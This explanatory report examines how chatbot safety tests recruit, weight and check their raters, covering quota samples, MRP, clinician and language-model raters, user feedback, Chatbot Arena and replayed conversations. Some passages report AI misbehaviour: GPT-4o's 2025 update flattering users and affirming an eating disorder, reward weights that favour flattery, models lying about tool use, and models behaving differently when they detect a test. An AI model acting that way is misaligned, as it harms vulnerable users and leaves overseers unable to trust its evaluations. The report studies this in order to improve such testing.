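Tests also leave out speakers of some languages, and these ethical problems don't explain why. Adults who speak Portuguese or Arabic can consent as easily as those who speak English, and they make up a far larger share of users than people in crisis do. If 5% of users speak a language, a random panel of 300 users will include about 15 of its speakers, and the chance of including none is about two in ten million. If a panel of that size has none, the recruitment rules are almost certainly the cause.

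Adding countries doesn't necessarily add languages. Anthis and colleagues recruited raters in India and Nigeria, but only English speakers. The Nigerian raters trusted the chatbots more than American raters did and found them more humanlike. Those results can't show how a Nigerian who speaks only Hausa would judge a chatbot, or how well a chatbot would answer in Hausa.

Some users are left out for more than one reason. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens entirely from American accounts, and Deng and colleagues admitted only fluent English speakers without serious mental-health conditions. If 5% of ChatGPT's users used a particular language, about 60,000 of those users would show signs of suicidal planning each week. Testing the chatbot with ordinary speakers of that language and with suicidal English speakers would still not show whether it recognises a veiled reference to suicide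 in that language.

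## Making the panel resemble the users

A developer whose panel is too old or too American can recruit different people or give some people's verdicts more weight. The third premise of the argument about biased samples is that nobody makes such corrections, and this is largely true for the research chatbots. Google tried to recruit a representative set of judges for LaMDA, but in the published safety scores for both LaMDA and BlenderBot, every rater's vote counted equally, whatever share of users that rater represented. Pollsters have long corrected samples like these, and a few chatbot studies have begun to use their methods.

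### Quotas and weights

Quota recruitment matches the panel to the users on chosen traits, such as age and language, before anyone rates a reply. The developer finds out what share of users falls into each group and reserves the same share of places on the panel. If 20% of users belong to a group, that group gets 200 of 1,000 places. Applicants answer a few screening questions, and recruitment closes for each group once its places are full.

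Post-stratification corrects the results afterwards, by reweighting each group to its share of users. Suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 testers came from B. Each of them gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, and each of the other 950 gets 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.842. If the invented model X gave an unsafe reply to 7 of the 50 and 19 of the 950, the raw unsafe rate is 2.6%. The weighted rate is

(7 × 4 + 19 × 0.842) / 1,000 = 4.4%,

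which is the true rate among users.

The price is precision, because 50 people now speak for a fifth of the audience. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective sample size gives

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (50 × 4² + 950 × 0.842²) ≈ 679.

The weighted panel is therefore about as precise as 679 equally weighted testers, provided that verdicts vary equally within each group. Verdicts on model X vary more in group B, where unsafe replies are more common, so weighting loses more precision than this figure suggests. The 4.4% estimate has a margin of error of about 2.1 points, the same as a random sample of 380 users would give.

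| Panel of 1,000 testers, one reply each | Estimate for all users | 95% margin (points) | 95% margin for B's own rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from B, unweighted | 2.6% | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| 50 from B, weighted | 4.4% | 2.1 | 9.6 |
| 200 from B | 4.4% | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 500 from B, weighted | 4.4% | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Recruiting the right raters works better than relying on weights to correct a poorly chosen panel. The design in the last row is the best here because it measures B's own rate about three times as precisely as the original panel, with no loss of precision in the overall estimate. Kish's formula gives that panel an effective size of only 735, so a developer who relied on the formula alone would reject it.

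### Many traits at once

Weighting gets harder as the number of traits grows. Six age bands, ten languages and five reasons for using a chatbot make 300 combinations, or cells. With 1,000 testers, cells would average about three people each, and many cells would be empty. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) describes the same problem in a survey of 2,002 people and notes that researchers often merge sparse cells without theoretical justification.

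Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) fills the gaps with a statistical model. The researcher first fits a regression to the individual verdicts:

ln(odds of "unsafe") = base + age effect + language effect + purpose effect.

The model is multilevel because it treats the language effects, say, as a family whose spread it estimates from the data. It then pulls the estimate for each language towards the average, and pulls hardest where there are few raters. In simplified form, a language with n raters and a raw unsafe rate of r gets the estimate

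(n × r + k × m) / (n + k),

where m is the average across languages and k is larger when languages differ little. Take m = 10% and k = 16. If two of four Swahili-speaking raters call a reply unsafe, their 50% shrinks to 18%. With 50 out of 100, it would shrink only to about 44%.

The researcher next uses the regression to predict an unsafe rate y_c for every cell, including the empty ones. The last step averages these predictions using π_c, each cell's share of the users:

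unsafe rate among users = Σ π_c · y_c.

*Multilevel regression with poststratification for the national level Viber/Street poll* (2020), on the presidential election in Belarus, divides the population into 700 cells by sex, age, education, region and type of area.

MRP can correct for very unrepresentative samples. Messy Matters' *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data* describes a poll run on the Xbox gaming platform in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. It drew more than 750,000 responses, only 7% of them from women. After adjustment, its estimates were in line with those of leading poll analysts.

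Shrinking can hide a safety problem that affects a small group, though. If Swahili speakers really do get unsafe replies half the time and four raters report it, the method will still pull the estimate for their group most of the way toward the overall rate. It reduces average error across groups by assuming that a group with little data resembles the others, but safety tests are partly meant to find groups that don't.

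MRP also requires more information about the audience. It needs the full joint distribution of the traits (*Bounding MrP*, 2026), meaning, for example, the share of users who are under 25, write in Portuguese and want help with homework. OpenAI publishes many of its figures one trait at a time. An outsider can use those figures for raking, which repeatedly adjusts the weights until the panel matches the users on each trait separately.

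*Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared MRP with raking on a survey of Twitter users. Of 4,364 women married to men, 46% had kept their surname. Matching the sample to American women lowered the estimate to 29% with MRP and 26% with raking. MRP left the combination of education and decade of marriage badly out of balance, while raking happened to balance it. The two estimates are close, but both could be wrong, because both methods rely on the same assumption about the people in each cell.

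### The assumption that decides success

Weighting assumes that people with the same recorded traits would answer alike in the sample and in the population, which Giordano and colleagues call invariance. In a chatbot test, this means that 19-year-old Brazilian raters must get the same kinds of replies as 19-year-old Brazilian users and judge them the same way. If they don't, weighting corrects each group's share of the sample but leaves the results within each group inaccurate.

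Online polls suggest that the assumption often fails. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) analysed more than 30,000 interviews that three companies conducted with volunteers for the Pew Research Center. Although the companies had filled demographic quotas, the results missed 24 official benchmarks by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The best weighting method reduced the average error to about 6 points.

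The choice of traits mattered more than the choice of method. Adding political traits such as party and voter registration to the usual demographics cut the average error by 1.4 points, whereas the most elaborate statistical methods never beat simple raking by more than 0.3 points. Raising the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 hardly helped. Mercer and colleagues did not test MRP, which needs a separate model for each question, but MRP with the wrong traits would have the same problem. For a chatbot panel, the traits equivalent to party and registration are probably how often people use chatbots and what they use them for.

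Matching a panel to the users' demographics works only if raters respond as users with the same demographics would, and payment can break this condition. Pew Research Center describes "bogus respondents" who rush through as many paid surveys as they can and disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers are looking for such people. In one benchmarking study, errors for young and Hispanic adults were on average nearly twice as large as for the general population.

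Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a poll in which one in five young Americans appeared to think the Holocaust was a myth. WPXI reported that when Pew put the question to its more rigorously recruited panel, only 3% of people under 30 agreed.

A chatbot's users are young, so weighting would magnify these errors. Suppose the true unsafe rate for people aged 18 to 24 is 2%, but one in ten panel members who claim that age clicks "safe" or "unsafe" at random. The group's measured rate becomes 6.8%. If the group supplies 11% of the raters, as in LaMDA's safety pool, the overall rate is about 0.5 points too high. Weighting the group to 30%, its share of ChatGPT messages, raises that error to 1.4 points.

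Screening is an imperfect remedy. In Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), matching people to voter records, one of three screening methods, increased the error because it threw out valid respondents.

Even honest raters can differ from users of the same age and country. A lonely student who opens a chatbot at night and a student of the same age who is paid to test it want different things from the conversation, and may expect different things too. In the Alexa Prize, recruited evaluators gave the bots lower scores than ordinary users did, although both groups were Alexa customers. Reweighting by age or country cannot be relied on to close a gap like this.

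Adding motive to the traits used for weighting doesn't help. Everyone on the panel is paid and no organic user is, so the panel has no unpaid members to give extra weight to.

A developer can at least check the weighting, much as Mercer and colleagues did, by asking the panel questions whose answers among users are already known. If the weighted panel raises health or schoolwork far less often than users of the same age and country do, the traits used for weighting are not enough. A match would be reassuring, but it wouldn't prove that the panel judges safety as users do.

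### A balanced panel and its rankings

HUMAINE, a public leaderboard, is the largest attempt to apply these methods to chatbots. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. All three work for Prolific, which sells access to its panel and would benefit if developers decided they needed balanced samples.

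The researchers set quotas for 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant chose a topic and chatted with two anonymous models at once, sending every message to both. After at least three turns, the participant picked a winner or declared a tie on each of five qualities, including "Trust, Ethics & Safety".

Petrova and colleagues converted these choices into scores with a model in which

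P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν).

Here ν sets how common ties are, and η is A's advantage over B for that rater. The advantage combines the general difference in quality with adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Averaging the adjustments, weighted by census shares, gives each model's score for the whole population. Because the adjustments are added together, the researchers need census shares for each trait but not for every combination of traits. But this assumes that being young shifts a Black rater's preferences exactly as much as a White rater's.

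Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. But a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of this movement is noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. The researchers balanced the group sizes, though, so noise should affect all three traits about equally and probably doesn't explain the extra movement by age.

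Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or older. In the United Kingdom it fell from second to tenth. The choice of population therefore affects which model ranks first. Petrova and colleagues weighted their results to the census, but people under 35 send about two-thirds of ChatGPT's messages. A developer with mostly young American users could reasonably prefer Magistral to the leaderboard's top model.

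Quotas for one trait can also leave another unbalanced. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reuses HUMAINE votes on 15 models and lists 14,266 votes from one ethnic group and 1,392 from another, probably because most of the people who filled the age and party quotas came from the same ethnic group.

None of this shows that balancing the panel changes a safety ranking. On "Trust, Ethics & Safety", 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when raters chose an overall winner. The models may have been about equally safe, or the conversations may have given them few chances to differ in safety. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and sport was the second most common subject after health. Petrova and colleagues favour the second explanation and recommend specially designed scenarios for sensitive topics.

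The panel may also have behaved differently from users in those conversations. Requests for information, personal advice, planning, technical help and decision support made up 89% of the conversations, which leaves at most 11% for writing, one of the three main uses of ChatGPT. The two studies classify conversations differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, participants were free to choose their topics and mostly seem to have looked for something to ask.

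### Clinicians instead of crowdworkers

Some developers use specialist raters, who may recognise dangers that crowdworkers and users would miss. Stanford University's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, published in July 2026, reports that the largest developers now employ psychologists and psychiatrists to rate replies. Specialists don't need to resemble the users, but the result shouldn't depend on which specialist the developer hires.

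Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, measured how closely three certified psychiatrists agreed when rating chatbot replies. After 90 minutes of training, each psychiatrist rated the same 360 replies from four chatbots on eight qualities, using a detailed five-point scale. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Anything below 0.40 counts as poor agreement.

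The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on ADHD. In interviews, one said they always checked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe reply could be so cold that the person would close the chat and not try again. The third looked for cultural context and wanted chatbots to state their limits explicitly.

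The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for clarity about the chatbot's limits, because hardly any reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The first accepted replies that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that the first psychiatrist scored 4 on this quality, the third gave 163 a 2, so averaging their scores would produce a 3 that represents neither opinion.

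The low correlations overstate the problem for some purposes. This version of the measure is lower when one rater is consistently stricter than the others, even if they all rank the replies in the same order. A constant difference in strictness doesn't distort a developer's comparison of two chatbots. The measure also falls when nearly all replies get similar scores, and the third psychiatrist's scores for severity and likelihood of harm averaged 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5.

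Jafari and colleagues interpret those two averages as a sign that the third psychiatrist saw more danger than the others did. But they also say that 5 is the best score on every quality. If that is right, their interpretation is backwards, and this psychiatrist considered the replies almost harmless.

Three people are too few to show how common each opinion is. According to Stanford University, the researchers also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference and found them almost evenly split. But the poll took place at a presentation about disagreement between experts, which makes it a weaker test than independent ratings.

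Raters agreed much more in other studies, which asked narrower questions. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a structured set of questions for rating how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Practising clinicians who used it to rate the same simulated conversations had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement among raters who used criteria developed with clinicians to judge replies to people with symptoms of psychosis.

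Narrow questions can produce agreement among raters by leaving the disputed judgment to whoever writes the questions. The three Stanford psychiatrists could presumably have agreed on whether a reply mentioned that the chatbot was an AI, but they differed over how much that mattered. Letting the question writer decide may be the right approach, since a developer has to adopt some standard, but the developer should then make that standard public.

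### Language models as raters

Language models are the cheapest substitute. A developer can instruct one to answer as a 60-year-old woman in Lagos and seem to fill any gap in the panel. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested how well 45 models predict the spread of human answers, using 20 collections of surveys and experiments with participants from more than 130 countries. Their score is

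S = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of an even guess),

where the error is the share of answers that would have to change for the prediction to match the people.

Suppose that 80% of people choose one of two options. A 50/50 guess is off by 30 points. A model that predicts 62/38 is off by 18 points and scores 40. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8. Ten models scored below zero, which means they did worse than a 50/50 guess would have.

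The errors were worst where a representative panel matters most. Training a model to follow instructions improved its predictions on questions where people largely agreed, but made them worse on the questions that divided people most. Models also predicted particular groups less accurately than the general population. The loss was 1 to 2 points for groups defined by age or gender and largest, at 10 points, for groups defined by religious practice. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed strongly, so these losses are probably near the upper limit.

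Larger models scored higher, so 2026 models may do better than the ones tested. Hu and colleagues advise against relying on such simulations where mistakes could cause harm.

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, tested simulated raters on chatbot safety, using the 350 conversations in DICES, the dataset built to measure disagreement between groups. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average human rating. That was better than the typical individual rater (0.51) but worse than the average of three randomly chosen raters (0.72), and most safety tests use a small panel like this.

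GPT-4 called 27 conversations safe that most people called unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot had given innocuous-sounding advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. The conversations that GPT-4 called unsafe and most people called safe usually involved stereotypes or neutral replies to hateful remarks.

Movva and colleagues then asked GPT-4 which of two ethnic groups would find a conversation less safe. Its answers were almost unrelated to the real differences. This is a serious obstacle to using such a model to fill gaps in a panel, because post-stratification requires knowing how the missing group differs from the rest, and GPT-4 could predict only what people think on average.

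Simulated experts have done better, at least with structured questions. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of the VERA-MH questions, reports agreement of 0.81 between GPT-4o and the clinicians' consensus. GPT-4o was more lenient than the clinicians in judging whether chatbots guided people to human care, and stricter in judging whether chatbots checked that someone was at risk. On a less structured task, *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) found that a language model matched the clinicians' majority on safety 71.6% of the time, while an individual clinician matched it 80.0% of the time.

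### What to publish, and what it costs

Readers can't judge any of these corrections unless the developer describes the panel. At a minimum, they need to know the number of raters, how the developer recruited, screened and paid them, and their breakdown by age, country, language and experience with chatbots. If the raters were specialists, their field and approach matter too. Stanford University reports that its researchers want developers to publish their reliability figures and the clinical framework behind their ratings.

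The instructions raters receive matter as much as who the raters are. DICES includes detailed information about its raters, but Movva and colleagues note that it came without the full guidelines those raters followed. The rule for combining votes also matters, since it can determine whether a minority's objection counts.

Agreement figures need a correction for chance. If two raters each call a random 90% of replies safe, they will still agree 82% of the time. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) criticises OpenAI's InstructGPT paper for reporting 72–77% agreement between its contractors without this correction.

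Developers should report each group's result with the number of people and the margin of error. For model X, the developer could report an unsafe rate of 4.4% (2.3% to 6.5%) after weighting by group membership, and a rate of 14% (about 4% to 24%) in group B, based on 50 people. Readers could then see from the wide range that the developer knows little about B.

A developer should also state which people its safety claim covers. A panel of American adults can support only the narrower claim "safe for adults who write in English in the United States", not "safe" in general. If the developer weights its results, it should say whether it weighted them to match a national census or the chatbot's actual users, because HUMAINE's rankings show that the two could produce different winners.

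Panels that better resemble the users are not very expensive. HUMAINE paid £9 an hour for a task that typically took 15 minutes, so its roughly 24,000 comparisons cost about £54,000 before any fees or staff time. At that rate, the 1,000 testers of model X would cost £2,250. If B made up 5% of the platform's members, finding 200 of them would mean screening about 4,000 people, which would add £600 at a minute each. Reaching the same precision by weighting a larger panel instead would take about 2,750 testers and cost nearly £4,000 extra.

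Specialists cost far more per hour than crowdworkers, and their reviews take many hours. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), human experts needed between 80 and 170 hours to review 1,000 conversations with ten replies each. The same study found that language models inflated the scores when they did the reviewing, so a developer can't hand all of it over to them.

Privacy is the harder constraint. If a language has only four raters, a table that also splits them by age and sex could reveal who gave which verdict. Developers can reduce this risk by using broad age bands and withholding results for very small groups. The developers of Kardia-R1, an emotional-support chatbot, collected no personal details, which avoids the risk but makes weighting impossible.

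Weighting also requires information about users, who have not agreed to be studied. To match a panel to users by religion or mental health, a developer would have to ask users about these things or infer them from private conversations, and a leak of that data could do more harm than a slightly biased safety score. Age, country and language are better traits to start with, because developers already hold or estimate them for other purposes, and HUMAINE found its largest disagreements between age groups.

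## Using real users' conversations and feedback

One view is that deployment is the best test of a chatbot, because the users themselves do the testing. They have their own reasons for asking, and they already come in the right mix of ages, countries and languages, so the developer doesn't have to weight a panel to resemble them. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, describe this as the promise of a public release, because the resulting data should match what organic users want more closely than data from researcher-designed tasks.

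How good a test it is depends on what the developer records.

| Evidence | How the developer gets it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up and down | Users click a button beside a reply | Whether the people who click liked the reply |
| A/B test | The developer randomly gives users the old or the new version | Which version people like or use more |
| Logged conversations | People or programs grade a sample of real exchanges | How often replies break the developer's criteria |
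| Staged release | A small group gets the new version first | Faults that appear quickly and that somebody notices |
| Public voting site | Visitors compare two anonymous models | Which reply the visitors prefer |

Clicks can misrepresent how many replies are bad, because users click more readily on some replies than on others. Suppose that 2% of replies are bad, and that users give a thumbs down to 20% of the bad ones and a thumbs up to 2% of the good ones. About 17% of all clicks will then be thumbs down, more than eight times the true rate of bad replies. The number of flags per message can instead underestimate that rate, as it did for BlenderBot 3, whose users flagged few of the replies that crowdworkers found inappropriate.

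An A/B test runs both versions over the same period, so it avoids the change in visitors that may have distorted the comparison between two sizes of BlenderBot 3. But it compares the versions only on what the developer measures, and OpenAI chose the wrong measures in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

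The fault was sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account from the same week, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gives a fuller explanation and reports that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

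*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them. Because the user was pretending, OpenAI could have found this fault before release without recruiting anyone who was ill.

OpenAI's offline evaluations had tested the update on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations, which could block a release, mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

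OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users. The test measured their thumbs up and down, their choices between replies shown side by side, and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the new version.

The warning came from expert testers, who talk with each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some disliked the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's unease outweighed good scores and satisfied users. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

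The cause was probably in training. The score that guides ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and down. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with changes affecting memory and the use of fresher data, weakened its main signal, which had limited sycophancy. The thumbs ratings may therefore not be the only cause.

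An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could have such a large effect. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the flattering reply wins when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w,

which simplifies to w > 1/3. If the developer raises w from 0.30 to 0.35, the model goes from learning candour to learning flattery.

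OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also give more weight to expert testers' impressions, try some updates first with volunteer users in an "alpha" phase, and list known limitations even for small updates. The company admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus.

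### Why approval is not safety

A more representative A/B test would probably not have stopped the release. In the earlier formula for the error of a safety test, a perfect sample has p_g = q_g for every group, which leaves

Σ q_g · (t_g − r_g).

Here r_g is still the unsafe rate for group g, but t_g is now the share of replies that members of the group dislike. People may like a reply that harms them. For instance, someone who has decided to stop taking their medication may prefer a chatbot that congratulates them. In that case t_g is smaller than r_g, and feedback from more users or a better mix of users will not remove the difference.

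Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* makes a similar point about training, describing sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators so that replies look better without being better. Paid raters have such quirks too, but users have a personal stake in the answer, so they may find it harder than a stranger would to dislike praise for their own plan.

Ordinary A/B tests also detect approval much sooner than harm. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in a rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

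n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent replies. If the share of liked replies rises from 5% to 6%, about 8,100 replies per version are enough. If dangerous replies double from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, each version needs about 235,000, and somebody has to recognise the dangerous ones.

In its first account, OpenAI proposed giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help with flattery that people tire of or come to regret, but not with users who grow dependent on the chatbot and stay satisfied.

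Real use revealed the fault within days, after the offline tests had missed it. OpenAI says such use helps it spot subtle problems in tone or style that it can't always predict. The episode is therefore good evidence that a developer should watch a chatbot closely after release, but it gives little support for letting users' approval decide whether to release it.

### Voters who choose themselves

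Chatbot Arena, a public voting site that started in 2023, depends entirely on volunteers. Anyone can enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for one of them. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that developers commonly use to train reward models. On the site's scale, leaving ties aside, the chance that A, with score s_A, beats B, with score s_B, is

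P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 51.6%.

Visitors come to the site to compare chatbots, which most people who use one for homework help never do. Their votes also reflect their own tastes, and the blogger Simon Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers can overfit their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site. It describes the votes as choices of the more helpful reply, so a high score is little evidence of safety.

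The scores are disputed even as a measure of preference. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers and found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models.

They also found that the site showed some companies' models far more often than others. OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. The site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

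When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They recommended that Arena publish every score, limit private testing, show models more evenly and apply the same retirement rules to all of them. Several of the researchers had submitted models from the company Cohere to the site, and they say this experience prompted the study.

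LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects several of these claims. The organisers say that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit private versions, as Cohere itself had done with nine models in 2025. They admit showing the best models more often, to improve the experience for visitors. They also point out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so it doesn't show how the training would affect a model's score with human voters.

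LMArena and its critics, Singh and colleagues, roughly agree on the share of open models. LMArena puts it at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and count open-weight models separately, and the two groups total 38.6%. LMArena's accusation that its critics reported 8.8% leaves out the open-weight models.

LMArena estimates that a company gains about 11 points by picking its best score after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, chance moves a model's score by about six points. If a company tested 27 identical versions, the luckiest would typically score about 13 points too high, which would raise its win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to about 52%. LMArena nevertheless promised to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come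 in if its developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

A company's private versions differ, however, so which one scores best depends not only on luck. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models, but "best" here means the version these voters like most. A company that chooses among 27 versions this way favours whatever pleases the voters, including flattery if they enjoy it, much as OpenAI's thumbs signal did.

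### Users who give false feedback

Some users mislabel replies on purpose. Ju and colleagues studied how much such trolls harm a safety classifier trained on users' labels. They took real messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled, assigned about ten to each invented user, and made half of these users trolls. The main kind of troll reversed 80% of its labels, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. A classifier trained on this data had an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when every user was honest.

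Their most successful filter trains a program on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels in the rest. It discards everything from users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often, then removes any remaining messages on which label and prediction disagree. This cut the error rate from 31% to 12%. Checking messages one at a time, without considering who sent them, cut it only to 19%.

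| What the trolls do | Error without a filter | Error with the two-step filter | Error if all bad labels are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse most labels | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Reverse most labels on deliberately difficult messages | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Often label at random | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Write only disguised unsafe messages and mark them safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

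The filter made the results worse in the last row. Nobody in that data labels disguised unsafe messages correctly, so the program has no correctly labeled examples of them to learn from. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that these trolls are also realistic.

Discarding users can remove sound data even when the filter works. Against the main kind of troll, it caught 83% of the bad examples, but nearly half of what it discarded was sound. It could also discard an honest user who keeps recognising a coded insult that others miss, as could an automatic rule for dropping raters who often disagree with the rest.

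Ju and colleagues also tried a gentler version on 527 messages that people sent to BlenderBot 3. This version scored each message partly on the same person's other messages, and identified bad ones better than a method that looked at each message alone. But the crowdworkers who supplied the correct answers judged only whether each message was a good response, so an honest user who wandered off topic could count as a troll.

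### Replaying real conversations

Developers can also grade conversations directly instead of relying on clicks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this before releasing a new model. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A language model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. After release, the researchers apply the same checks to real conversations to see whether they predicted the rates of misbehaviour correctly.

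They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On the categories that both methods covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, little better than chance. The difficult prompts also come from real users, but choosing them because they caused failures seems to have made them a poor guide to ordinary use.

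Predicting the exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in only 11 of 20 categories than a guess that nothing would change, and its average score was no better. Many rates had hardly moved, which favours such a guess. In the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8.

The simulation's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model makes a pointless web search, using the search tool as a calculator. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to technical differences between the simulation and the live product, such as how tools behave. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users wrote between releases therefore contributed less to the errors than the technical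 differences did.

However, the sample includes only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People discussing something shameful or dangerous may be especially likely to use a temporary chat.

An accurate forecast also doesn't prove that the checks are right, because the same language model grades both the simulated and the real replies. If the model doesn't recognise a coded insult, it will miss it in both sets, and the two rates will still match. Replaying real conversations means the test uses messages from real users, but it doesn't correct the model's grading errors.

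Outside researchers can't normally see a company's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the same method in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to a chatbot. The predicted rates differed from ChatGPT's real ones by a factor of about three on average, although the conversations were two to three years old. Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to longer tasks with tools, which are rare in WildChat.

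Using real messages also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. It is not obvious whether models behave better or worse when they recognise one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about how evaluators would judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

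### Single prompts and whole conversations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's reply makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. Single-prompt tests can miss this. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

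Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question seems harmless, but together they suggest a plan to target vulnerable people. To test for this, Anthropic has one model play the user and adapt to the replies. The tested model fails the whole conversation if any reply is inappropriate.

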